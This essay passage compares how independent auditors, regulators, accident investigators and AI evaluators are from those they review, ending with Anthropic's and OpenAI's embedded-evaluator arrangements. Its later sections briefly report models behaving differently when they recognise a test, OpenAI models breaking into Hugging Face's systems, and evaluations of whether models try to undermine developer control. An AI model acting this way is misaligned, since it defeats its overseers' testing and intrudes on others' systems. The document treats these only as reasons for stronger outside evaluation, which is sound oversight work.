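Andersen would have passed the test, because Enron provided less than 1% of its worldwide revenue of more than $8 billion. The share must have been far larger for the partner in charge of the Enron audit. An evaluator should therefore calculate this share for the team and the lead reviewer as well as for the whole organisation.

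### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on what happens when the reviewed party loses these powers comes from India. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with Gujarat's environmental regulator. Since 1996, industrial plants there with a high potential for pollution had been required to hire a private auditor, who measured their emissions three times a year and reported to the regulator.

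The sample was all 473 plants that the audit rule covered in two industrial regions. The researchers picked about half of them at random for a new system with four parts:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Plants under the old system paid about 24,000 on average, which was often less than it cost to take the measurements.
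3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. The researchers called these visits backchecks.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the backchecks earned more.

The researchers also carried out backchecks at some plants under the old system. Auditors reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne dust, but the backchecks found that 59% did. Many auditors were evidently making up figures, since nearly three quarters of the audit readings for dust fell in a narrow band just below the limit, compared with 19% of the backcheck readings.

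Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by 80%, to about 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when they worked under the new one, so the improvement was not due to better auditors.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants in the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

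The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from taking the choice of auditor away from the plants. Every plant in the new system got all the changes at once, and there were too few plants to test each change separately. The changes also depend on one another. If plants had still chosen their auditors, central payment would not have stopped them from shopping for a lenient one. A randomly assigned auditor on the old fee could not have afforded to measure anything, and a well-paid auditor whom nobody checked could have taken a bribe.

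Two comparisons offer clues about the effects of individual parts of the new system. Auditors' pollution readings rose by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began. Auditors who had recently been backchecked at an old-system plant also seemed to report more accurately at such plants. Neither comparison was randomized, so other factors could have contributed.

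Pollution is also easier to check than most things reviewers examine, because a second team can put the same instrument in the same chimney. Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other sectors. AI evaluation has no exact equivalent, but a second laboratory could repeat a random fifth of an evaluator's tests on the same version of the model. Random assignment without such checks would reproduce only part of what worked in Gujarat.

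### Bias without dishonesty

Auditors who invent readings do so knowingly, but Don Moore, Philip Tetlock and colleagues argued in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (2006) that accountants more often go wrong without noticing. They called this process moral seduction. An auditor who wants to keep a client looks for reasons to accept its figures, and accounting rules usually leave enough room to find some. Each concession is small, but it becomes the normal treatment the next year, and objecting to it then would mean admitting that last year's audit was wrong.

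If this is right, penalties will do less than legislators hope, because people who believe they are being objective don't expect to be punished. Telling reviewers to be impartial would not help much either. The remedy would be to take the four powers away from the client, so that reviewers no longer have a reason to want a particular answer.

The paper is mainly theoretical and draws on psychological research into how people's wishes affect their reading of ambiguous evidence. Its theory is hard to test on real audits because an auditor who knowingly gives in to a client has every reason to call the decision an honest judgement. Duflo and colleagues cite earlier work by Max Bazerman, one of Moore's co-authors, suggesting that auditors deeply involved in a client's interests are psychologically unable to stay impartial. They saw their experiment as a test of whether better incentives could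 overcome such ties. The incentives clearly worked, but the experiment also replaced the auditors whom plants had chosen with strangers, and much of the false reporting was deliberate. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about an honest auditor who has worked with the same client for years.

Moore and colleagues also argued that reform is rare because accounting firms care about the rules all the time, while the public cares only after a scandal, so the firms can wait for public interest to fade and then lobby. The SEC's proposal to exempt most companies from an Enron-era test would fit this pattern, but it would also fit a simpler explanation, that the test costs many companies more than it is worth.

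### Credit ratings before 2008

A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay. Until the early 1970s, investors bought ratings from the agencies. The agencies then began to charge the companies and banks selling the debt. By the 2000s, a bank that had bundled home loans into securities could approach several agencies and hire the one whose preliminary view it liked best. The official inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis found that Moody's, one of the three largest agencies, eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006.

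The agencies had also relied on models that underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide, and an agency with no conflict of interest might have made the same mistake. Two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite help distinguish the effects of conflicts of interest from modeling errors. Griffin and Tang compared two teams inside a single agency that assessed the same kind of complex security. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the team that dealt with new business, and the gap between their assessments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by an agency that issuers paid and one that investors paid. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

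Neither study could randomly assign the payment model, so both are weaker evidence than the Gujarat study. But honest modeling errors should not grow with the amount of business an agency might lose.

Charging investors is difficult because ratings are easy to pass on, so many investors would use them without paying. Investors who already own a bond also don't want it downgraded, and may dislike bad news about it as much as the issuer does. In 2008, New York's attorney general got the agencies to agree to charge issuers upfront. This removed part of the reward for a favourable rating, but issuers could still choose which agency to use next time.

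### Reputation, lawsuits and rotation

There is a reasonable argument that who appoints and pays an auditor should not matter very much. Investors take an audit seriously only because they trust the auditor, so a firm that sells its approval loses the trust that makes its audits valuable. Linda DeAngelo argued in *Auditor Size and Audit Quality* (1981) that a large firm has the most to lose, because one exposed failure could drive away many other clients. Auditors can also face ruinous lawsuits. On this view, Andersen had no reason to risk $8 billion a year for $52 million.

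In January 2002 Andersen fired the partner in charge of the Enron audit over the destruction of thousands of documents, as Democracy Now!'s *Money and Connections Bought Enron Power* reported at the time. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice that June, and it stopped auditing listed companies within months. By the time the Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, little of the firm was left. The case shows that damage to a firm's reputation can punish it severely, but also that the prospect of such punishment was not enough to deter Andersen. This may be because the partners who dealt with Enron stood to lose a major client soon and with certainty, whereas the firm's ruin seemed remote.

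Whether reputation keeps a reviewer honest also depends on who hires the reviewer. Duflo and colleagues point out that when plants hired their own auditors, a reputation for leniency was worth money. An auditor's good name with the public is a safeguard only if the public, or someone acting for it, has a say in the next appointment. Reputation is also a better safeguard when failures come to light. If a company runs out of cash, its auditor's failures are eventually exposed, but an AI evaluator who misses a dangerous ability may never be found out if nobody uses that ability.

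Research has not settled whether auditors' consulting fees do harm. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) found more signs of manipulated profits at companies that bought more non-audit services from their auditors. Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003) found that this result depended on the measure of manipulation. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) found that, among companies in financial trouble, auditors with larger consulting fees were no less willing to warn that a client might fail.

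The findings on rotation are just as mixed. Three former SEC chairmen told Congress that companies should have to change their audit firm regularly, but Congress required only the partners to change. The European Union generally limits a firm to ten years with a listed client, though countries can allow extensions. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) found that auditors in China made more corrections to clients' accounts in a partner's last year before compulsory rotation and in the successor's first. A partner who knows that a colleague will soon read her files has a reason to be careful. But Carcello and Nagy (2004) found that fraudulent accounts were more common in an audit firm's first three years with a client, when the firm knows the business least.

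These researchers disagree partly because they could rarely tell whether a company's accounts were accurate. They had to infer the quality of an audit from unusual profits, warnings or later scandals, and companies that buy a lot of consulting differ from others in many ways. In Gujarat, the backchecks provided a direct measure of audit accuracy. The old system there already limited an audit firm to three consecutive years at a plant and threatened dishonest auditors with the loss of their licence, but auditors still misreported more than a quarter of the readings. Rotation seems to do little by itself if the reviewed party picks each new auditor.

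### The trust that pays Meta's Oversight Board

A company that wants an outside reviewer but has no law to rely on can have a third party hold the reviewer's funding. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, did this for its Oversight Board, which hears users' appeals against the company's decisions about what they may post. Kalkar and colleagues describe an irrevocable trust, so Meta cannot take its money back. The trust initially provided $130 million over six years, or about $22 million a year, and Meta has added to it from time to time.

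| Power | Who holds it | What influence Meta keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Appoint | Meta chose the first co-chairs and helped them choose other early members | Considerable at the start, less as members leave |
| Pay | The trust | Meta decides whether to add more money |
| Instruct | The board decides its cases under a charter | Meta wrote the charter, which limits what the board may hear |
| Dismiss | A member's contract is with the trust's company, and ending it needs the consent of trustees with fixed terms | Little over individual members |

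This arrangement gives members better protection than most outside reviewers have, and it protects individuals particularly well. Meta cannot respond to an unwelcome ruling by stopping next month's salaries, or ask for the removal of one troublesome member, as Enron did with Carl Bass.

The trust does much less to protect the board as an institution. Kalkar and colleagues note that the board relies wholly on Meta to keep the trust funded, so Meta can let the money run out without having to dismiss anybody. The board's independence also varies with the trust's balance. Members can risk annoying Meta just after a payment, but as the balance falls, they have more reason to consider how the people who decide on the next payment will react to a ruling. Their position is then much like that of the data protection supervisor who fears that the government will cut her term short.

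Meta could reduce this pressure by promising to keep three years of the board's costs in the trust, about $65 million at the initial rate, and to top it up every year by a fixed formula. If Meta then broke the promise, the board would have three years to finish its work, tell the public and look for other money. But a company can abandon a voluntary promise at any time. The threat would disappear only if someone other than Meta could make it pay, for instance under a law requiring companies to contribute to a common fund.

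## Separating investigators and regulators from industry and government

A public body avoids the Oversight Board's funding problem because taxes or compulsory fees pay for it, and the companies it examines cannot appoint or dismiss its members. But the government often can, and it may want a particular answer as much as any company does, for example because it flew the aircraft that crashed or promised voters that an industry would grow. A public body's independence therefore involves at least two separations, from the industry and from the government, and it may have only one of them. EU judges drew this distinction for data protection supervisors. In the United States, Congress acted on it twice in 1974, when it reorganised the investigation of transport accidents and the regulation of nuclear power.

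### Moving the crash investigators out of the department

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates air crashes and other serious transport accidents. When it opened in 1967, it was administratively part of the new Department of Transportation, although its members reached their own conclusions. The department also contained the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft and runs air traffic control, so the board often had to decide whether another part of its own department had contributed to a crash.

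The Independent Safety Board Act of 1974 took the National Transportation Safety Board out of the Department of Transportation. Congress reasoned that investigators might have to criticise other agencies and their officials, and that no agency could do this properly unless it was "totally separate and independent from any other department, bureau, commission, or agency". Members serve five-year terms, and the Act allowed the president to remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

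Congress let the board recommend safety changes but not order them, and this limit can have fatal consequences. In June 1972, a cargo door blew off a DC-10 over Ontario, but the crew landed the plane. The board recommended changes to the door's lock and the cabin floor. Instead of ordering them, the FAA informally agreed to let the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, ask airlines to modify the doors. In March 1974, a cargo door failed on another DC-10 near Paris, and all 346 people on board died.

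There is still a good reason not to let the board write safety rules. If it did, it would eventually have to investigate an accident that one of its own rules had helped cause, which accountants would call a self-review threat. It would also have to bargain with airlines over costs and then defend those bargains. Under the restriction, the board can recommend whatever it thinks would prevent the next accident. The Secretary of Transportation must respond to its recommendations within 90 days and explain any rejection.

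The board's separation from other agencies matters most when the government itself is under review. In January 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The Army and the FAA, whose controllers were directing both aircraft, are part of the executive branch. Eighteen months later, the board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, was still urging Congress to take further action, according to WTOP News' *After Reagan National midair collision probe, NTSB chair urges Congress to act* (2026). In November 2026, as the Army planned to resume practice flights in the area, the board's chief pressed for safety fixes first, Carter (2026) reports in *NTSB chief presses for safety fixes before Army resumes flights near DCA*.

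### Manufacturers as parties to an investigation

The board has only a few hundred employees and cannot keep an expert on every aircraft. It therefore names manufacturers, airlines and trade unions as "parties" to an investigation if they have technical knowledge it needs. Their engineers join groups, each led by one of the board's investigators, that examine the wreckage and records. The parties may propose conclusions in writing but take no part in the board's analysis, and only its members vote on the probable cause. Parties may not send lawyers or insurers to represent them.

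The manufacturer thus helps supply the evidence but does not control its interpretation. Its role is much smaller than that of Boeing's delegated staff, who made findings on the FAA's behalf. The board can also punish a party that breaks the rules. After Boeing gave journalists unpublished details in June 2024 about a panel that had blown out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight, the board cut off the company's access to information from the investigation and barred it from questioning witnesses at the hearing.

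The main danger is that a party will steer investigators away from its own mistakes. In *Safety in the Skies* (1999), Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues at the research organisation RAND pointed out that the parties are often the likely defendants in lawsuits over the same crash. US law reduces this motive by barring the board's reports as evidence in suits for damages, but doesn't remove it, because the facts investigators collect can still be used in court. RAND recommended that the board make more use of outside experts with no stake in the result.

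An AI evaluator who needs a developer's engineers to explain a model could divide the work in the same way. The engineers would answer questions and correct factual errors, and the evaluator would decide what the facts meant. She would also need legal powers like the board's to demand records, because otherwise the engineers could choose not to mention a problem.

### The Atomic Energy Commission's two jobs

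Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had to both encourage a civilian nuclear industry and protect the public from its dangers. A strict safety rule could raise the cost of the reactors the same commissioners were trying to get built. In 1965, the AEC decided not to publish an updated study of how much harm a large reactor accident could do, and it did not release the papers until 1973. At public hearings in 1972, some of its own experts said they doubted that the emergency cooling systems it had accepted would work.

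The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the AEC. Research and promotion went to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy, while licensing and safety went to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Distrust of the AEC was one reason for the split. Another was that President Nixon, after the 1973 oil embargo, wanted an agency that could concentrate on licensing and do it faster.

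Power companies now pay compulsory fees that cover most of the NRC's costs, but the fees give them little influence because Congress sets the budget. The split did less to separate the NRC from the government, because the promoters and regulators were now in different agencies but still under the same president. Congress tried to limit the president's influence by giving NRC commissioners fixed terms and the same protection from dismissal as members of the transportation board.

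In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months, as part of a plan to quadruple American nuclear capacity by 2050. He was setting both a target for the industry's growth and a timetable for its regulator, two jobs that the 1974 split was meant to keep apart. Faster decisions aren't necessarily less safe, and delay also does harm, because coal and gas plants pollute while a reactor waits for its licence.

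### The dismissals of 2025 and *Trump v. Slaughter*

On 5 May 2025, a White House personnel official emailed Alvin Brown, a member of the transportation board, to say that his position was terminated immediately. The email gave no grounds, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Brown v. Trump*. In June, the NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson was dismissed in a similar way. A White House spokeswoman defended his dismissal by saying that organisations work better when their leaders are "rowing in the same direction".

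Brown sued. Democracy Forward's *Brown v Trump amended complaint* (2025), which his lawyers filed, argued that Congress had meant to protect the board from political pressure by the president, and that its members did not exercise substantial executive power. The second point was crucial because a 1935 precedent, *Humphrey's Executor*, had allowed Congress to protect members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) from dismissal on the theory that their work mostly resembled that of a court or legislature.

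The Supreme Court overruled that precedent in *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026. Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter and another Democratic FTC commissioner because their service did not fit his administration's priorities. The Court held that the FTC exercises executive power because it writes binding rules, decides cases itself and sues on behalf of the United States. By the same reasoning, the president can very probably dismiss NRC commissioners too, because they write binding rules and grant licences.

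The Court did not say exactly where executive power ends. It noted that an earlier case had contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may merely help Congress to legislate. It also said that Congress could set up independent agencies to help it with its own functions. In December 2025, an appeals court opinion had suggested that the old protection might survive for purely advisory bodies (Democracy Docket, 2025). An accident investigator that cannot issue orders seemed to have a fair chance of keeping that protection.

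It failed in the district court, where a judge held on 31 October 2026 that members of the transportation board wield executive power and dismissed Brown's claims. The board's other work complicates the argument, because it also hears appeals from pilots whose licences the FAA has suspended or revoked. That resembles the adjudication that the Supreme Court called executive. A body that only investigated and reported to Congress might have a better claim to protection, though it would then depend on Congress.

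The lawsuit took almost as long as the rest of Brown's term, which was due to end on 31 December 2026. His successor had taken the oath in March, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Brown v. Deleeuw*. Even if the judge had reinstated him, Brown would have had only two months left to serve. A right to sue may therefore give a reviewer very little protection on its own, especially if a successor can do the job in the meantime.

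In *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Congressional Research Service expects that the president will also be able to remove members of dozens of other commissions at will. In the autumn, the Supreme Court declined to hear a dismissed labour board member's case, as Law360 reports in *Justices Won't Test NLRB Firing Protections After Slaughter*. The exception is the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, whose governors kept their protection in a separate ruling on the same day as *Slaughter*. The vote was five to four, and one governor, Lisa Cook, stays in her job while the lower courts finish her case, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026).

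Congress still has some weaker tools. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members to be present before an agency can act, as the transportation board's law already does, or requiring some votes from the minority party. Such rules discourage a president from dismissing most of a commission when he needs it to approve something, but they don't deter a president who would be glad if an investigation stalled.

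### Should a president be able to dismiss them?

The best argument for presidential control is democratic accountability, which Germany also invoked for its data protection supervisors. The Court said that when officials exercise power badly, people should know "whom to blame—and whom to fire". Rogers (2026) points out in *The executive branch needs an executive* that voters can fire a president but not a commissioner. A more practical argument is that a regulator with no political superior may become far too cautious, because people blame a nuclear regulator for an accident but seldom for the reactors it never allowed.

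The Court added that agencies protected from the president are not free of politics, because they tend to become more dependent on Congress. It took this point partly from a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, who is now a justice and joined the dissent. Her point has some merit, since Congress controls an agency's budget and can call its leaders to hearings. But an agency that answers to two rivals may have more room to disagree with either than one that must please the president alone.

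The case for insulating officials is that they may otherwise try to please whoever can dismiss them, a danger EU judges called prior compliance. *A President Unbound* notes that the Supreme Court used to worry in a similar way about the "coercive influence" of the removal power. The problem is worse in safety work because a president gets credit for approving a popular project now, while the accident may happen under a successor. Justice Sotomayor, dissenting, warned that the majority had given presidents "a license to act in defiance of those very laws" that they must carry out.

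The accountability argument seems much stronger for regulators than for investigators. Writing a rule involves choosing between safety, cost and freedom, and there is a good democratic case for letting elected leaders make that choice. Finding out why two aircraft collided involves no such choice, and voters need the answer to hold a president responsible for the agencies involved. Letting the president dismiss investigators in the name of accountability may therefore leave voters knowing less about what they are judging.

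### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The Department of Homeland Security set up the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022, under an order from President Biden, to learn from major computer intrusions as the transportation board learns from crashes. It had few of the transportation board's protections. About half of its members worked in the private sector, some for large technology and security companies. The rest were federal officials, whose agencies were often victims of the intrusions and had sometimes failed to prevent them. The review board could not compel anyone to give it evidence, and it had no statute of its own.

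Biden's order told the board to begin with the SolarWinds attack, in which Russian hackers had broken into several federal agencies. The board instead studied a flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software. A SolarWinds review could have embarrassed both the government and Microsoft, whose products the hackers had exploited, though this does not prove that anyone changed the subject to avoid embarrassment.

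The board could still be very critical. In April 2024, it found that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate and that the company could have prevented an intrusion into senior officials' email. Members with a conflict of interest could stand aside, which gave some protection against industry influence. But a member might work for a rival of the company under review, so people could suspect even a harsh report of bias.

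In January 2025, the new administration dismissed the members of all the department's advisory committees, including this board. The board was then investigating how Chinese hackers had broken into American telephone companies. Its members had no fixed legal protection, so the administration could stop their work without going to court. The board was therefore weakly separated from the industry, which employed many of its members, and from the government, which employed the others and could dismiss them all.

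### Government AI institutes

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test AI models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks. Governments fund both, so neither needs to please developers to earn fees. AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and CAISI is part of NIST, the standards agency within the Department of Commerce. Ministers created AISI without an act of Parliament, and CAISI's predecessor also began without an act of Congress.

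Their superiors have already used the freedom this gives them. In February 2025, the British government changed the "Safety" in AISI's name to "Security" and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June, the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the American institute and gave it a new mission. Elected governments may reasonably set such priorities, but neither institute had a legal remit it could use to resist them.

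CAISI's mission, like the AEC's, combines oversight with support for industry. It is supposed to evaluate AI systems for national security risks, but also to be the industry's main contact in government and to protect American technology from burdensome foreign rules. AISI's parent department tries to attract AI investment to Britain. Neither institute licenses models, so the conflict is milder than it was at the AEC. Still, the department that employs the testers would not welcome a finding that a leading national company had released a dangerous model.

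These institutes differ most from the transportation board in their access to evidence. The board can take possession of wreckage and demand records, while the institutes have relied on voluntary agreements, like those that Anthropic and OpenAI signed with CAISI's predecessor in August 2024. A developer can therefore provide a model late or withhold it entirely, even if it cannot cut the institute's budget.

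| Body | Separation from industry | Separation from government | Access to evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transportation board | Strong, though manufacturers help to gather facts | Outside every department, but the president can dismiss members | Legal powers |
| NRC | Companies pay compulsory fees but cannot choose or dismiss commissioners | Separate from the agency that promotes nuclear power, but probably not protected from the president | Legal powers and its own inspectors at plants |
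| Cyber Safety Review Board, until January 2025 | Weak: companies employed many members | Weak: officials were members, and the department could dismiss everyone | Voluntary |
| AISI and CAISI | No fees, but developers control access | Weak: both are parts of departments | Mainly voluntary |

A law giving the institutes a right to test models would help with the last column. But it could make them less independent of the government than they look now if a minister could decide which developers they tested. The law would need to limit that choice, for example through published criteria that apply to every developer above a certain size.

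### Independence in law and in practice

The table mostly describes formal arrangements, which do not always predict how a body behaves. The political scientist Fabrizio Gilardi built an index that scores regulators' legal independence on factors such as their leaders' terms, their control of money and staff, and their obligations to the government. In *Policy Credibility and Delegation to Independent Regulatory Agencies* (2002), he found that European governments tended to grant regulators more independence where they most needed to make their promises credible. For example, an investor in a telephone network wants to know that the next minister won't rewrite the rules to win votes.

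Martino Maggetti then examined whether regulators with more legal independence were freer in practice from politicians and the companies they regulated. In *De Facto Independence after Delegation* (2007), he found that legal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice. The agency's age, its membership of European networks of regulators and the number of political actors who could block a change in policy all mattered. An older agency may have built up expertise and a reputation that make it harder to pressure, and foreign colleagues can give it support that its own government does not control.

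Maggetti studied only a few West European agencies, so the result does not show that legal protection is useless. In *Shall the Law Set Them Free?*, Hanretty and Koop (2013) counted it as a sign of political influence when agency heads left soon after a change of government. They found that agencies with stronger legal independence were also more independent in practice. The two studies may disagree partly because they measured different things. A law can protect an official's job fairly directly, but it has less effect on whether she listens too readily to the companies she meets every week.

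The transportation board is now an informal test of how much of a board's independence survives when the law doesn't protect its members from dismissal. Its chief was publicly pressing the Army less than four weeks after a judge held that the president could dismiss the board's members at will. This is encouraging, but people notice a public warning more easily than a finding that a nervous member left out. Comparing the board's treatment of government agencies before and after the dismissals would provide better evidence. For example, researchers could check how often the board named an agency's decisions among the causes of an accident and whether its members softened their staff's drafts.

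## Judging the outside evaluators of AI developers

Most outside evaluators of AI models receive no public money and have no legal right to evidence. They work at a developer's invitation, and the developer sets many of the conditions. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI invited several to work inside the companies as embedded evaluators. The companies and the evaluators have published enough of the terms for a reader to draw up rough profiles of the evaluators' independence.

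Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this was not enough. A model can do harm inside the company long before the public can use it. Much of the risk depends on how the company monitors its models and responds to bad behaviour, which a test of the model cannot measure. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Apollo is itself an evaluator and would benefit from wider access, but it has a good example to support its case. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo argues that the problem arose much too early in development for a test of the final version to catch it.

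### The September pledges and the dispute over publication

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the first pledge in a September essay. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes his promise of "ongoing, employee-like access" for an outside team such as METR. The team would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how the company trained its models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised similar access on 12 September.

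Both companies also promised evaluators freedom to publish. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" days later. But on 13 October, Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The sources said the companies feared that evaluators' staff would take secrets to rivals. Measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

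The Reuters report suggests that the two sides had not agreed on what "editorial independence" meant. It does not establish that either company broke its pledge, because its sources were anonymous and described positions in a negotiation.

The worry about secrets is genuine and hard to resolve, because a developer can have an honest reason to cut the passage that readers most need. Another person told Reuters that what developers regard as crucial secrets can overlap with what evaluators need to judge a model's risk. For instance, knowing the amount of computing power behind a model might help a rival copy it, but might also help the public judge how fast models are improving.

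The proposed measures would also affect independence. Employees would probably speak less freely to an evaluator if a colleague were listening. A ban on working for two developers at once would keep a rival from influencing the evaluator, but it would make her depend more on the one developer that gave her access.

### Anthropic's terms

Two days after the Reuters report, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that METR sent six people and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. According to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, the six have company hardware and a workspace, and can use internal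 tools almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors.

METR does not have full control of its text, despite the lack of a veto. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information from that assessment. METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

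Anthropic says evaluators need expertise and independence. It defines independence as having no equity in the company being evaluated and no financial or operational dependence on it. This is more useful than most claims of independence because it specifies whom the evaluator must be independent of and lists ties that somebody could check. Read literally, though, the operational condition would rule out every embedded evaluator, including METR's team, which works in Anthropic's workspace on Anthropic's machines. Anthropic presumably means that an evaluator should be able to survive without the company.

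Accenture, a large consulting firm, fits the definition less easily. Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator in September. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work. Its tasks include attacking models to find weaknesses, testing safeguards and assessing alignment (whether models pursue the aims their developer intended). Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026).

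Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, though it said that pooled or government funding would be better and that neither exists yet. This explanation is fair but incomplete, because a company can put some distance between itself and the body it funds, as Meta did by funding the Oversight Board through a trust.

Anthropic also named SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, as an evaluator. Anthropic was in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

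### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four evaluators with quite different tasks: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

- Apollo is sending six people for four months to find out whether models try to undermine their developer's control. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions: whether training encourages such subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it occurs when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable.
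- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. According to OpenAI's announcement, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes at length, METR will set its own priorities within that run. It can test intermediate versions of the model and read records of the training and monitoring. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on an assessment of OpenAI's monitoring systems.
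- Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will spend six weeks checking whether OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception and manipulation. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes access to a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses, and to their unedited reasoning.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training runs. It will publish some of what it learns, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

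Goodfire's work is therefore closer to consulting than to assurance. Mowshowitz also thinks it looks much like contract work. The work may still make OpenAI's models safer, but OpenAI should not count it as an outside check.

OpenAI keeps some control over what Apollo and Transluce publish. It may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI sees it before publication and can ask Transluce to redact non-public information. Both evaluators can tell readers how redactions affected their conclusions.

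Transluce is also not allowed to publish any results about models that only OpenAI uses. This is a serious limit, because harm inside the company is one of the main reasons for embedding evaluators. Transluce will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. It can take disputes over access or redactions to the same committee.

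Transluce calls the committee independent but does not say whom it is independent of. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy page critical of the company, nine of the foundation's 11 board members also sit on the company's board. The committee's independence depends on which of the 11 belong to it. If most of its members also sit on the company's board, it might be independent of OpenAI's managers but not of OpenAI itself.

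### When evaluators may use what staff tell them

Apollo may publish information from conversations with OpenAI's employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose this and explain how it limits the conclusions.

This rule has some merit. An engineer may know only part of the story, and a formal statement commits OpenAI to an account that others can later check. But the rule also lets OpenAI keep an employee's evidence out of the report if no document supports it.

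The limits on who may talk to Apollo seem harder to justify. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI approves a list of employees in advance. If anyone else approaches the evaluators, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. An engineer who suspects her managers of hiding a problem is unlikely to raise it under those rules. Boeing's delegated staff face a similar difficulty because they must by law report interference to their employer first.

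Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, and that the company expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's, so on this point OpenAI has not yet done what Altman promised.

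### Seven arrangements side by side

The referent in the table is the whole company named in brackets, not just the team that built the model. The process column includes the company's editorial control, because outsiders cannot use findings the company has cut.

| Arrangement | Role | Process | Credential | Principal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR (Anthropic) | Full, as far as is known | Partial: broad access and no veto, but Anthropic can redact evidence | None known | Partial: METR's policy is to take no fee, but Anthropic chose it and controls its access |
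| SecureBio (Anthropic) | Unknown | Unknown | None known | Partial at most: Anthropic chose it; payment unknown |
| Accenture (Anthropic) | Full, as far as is known | Unknown: the companies were still working out details in September | None known | None: Anthropic chose it and pays it |
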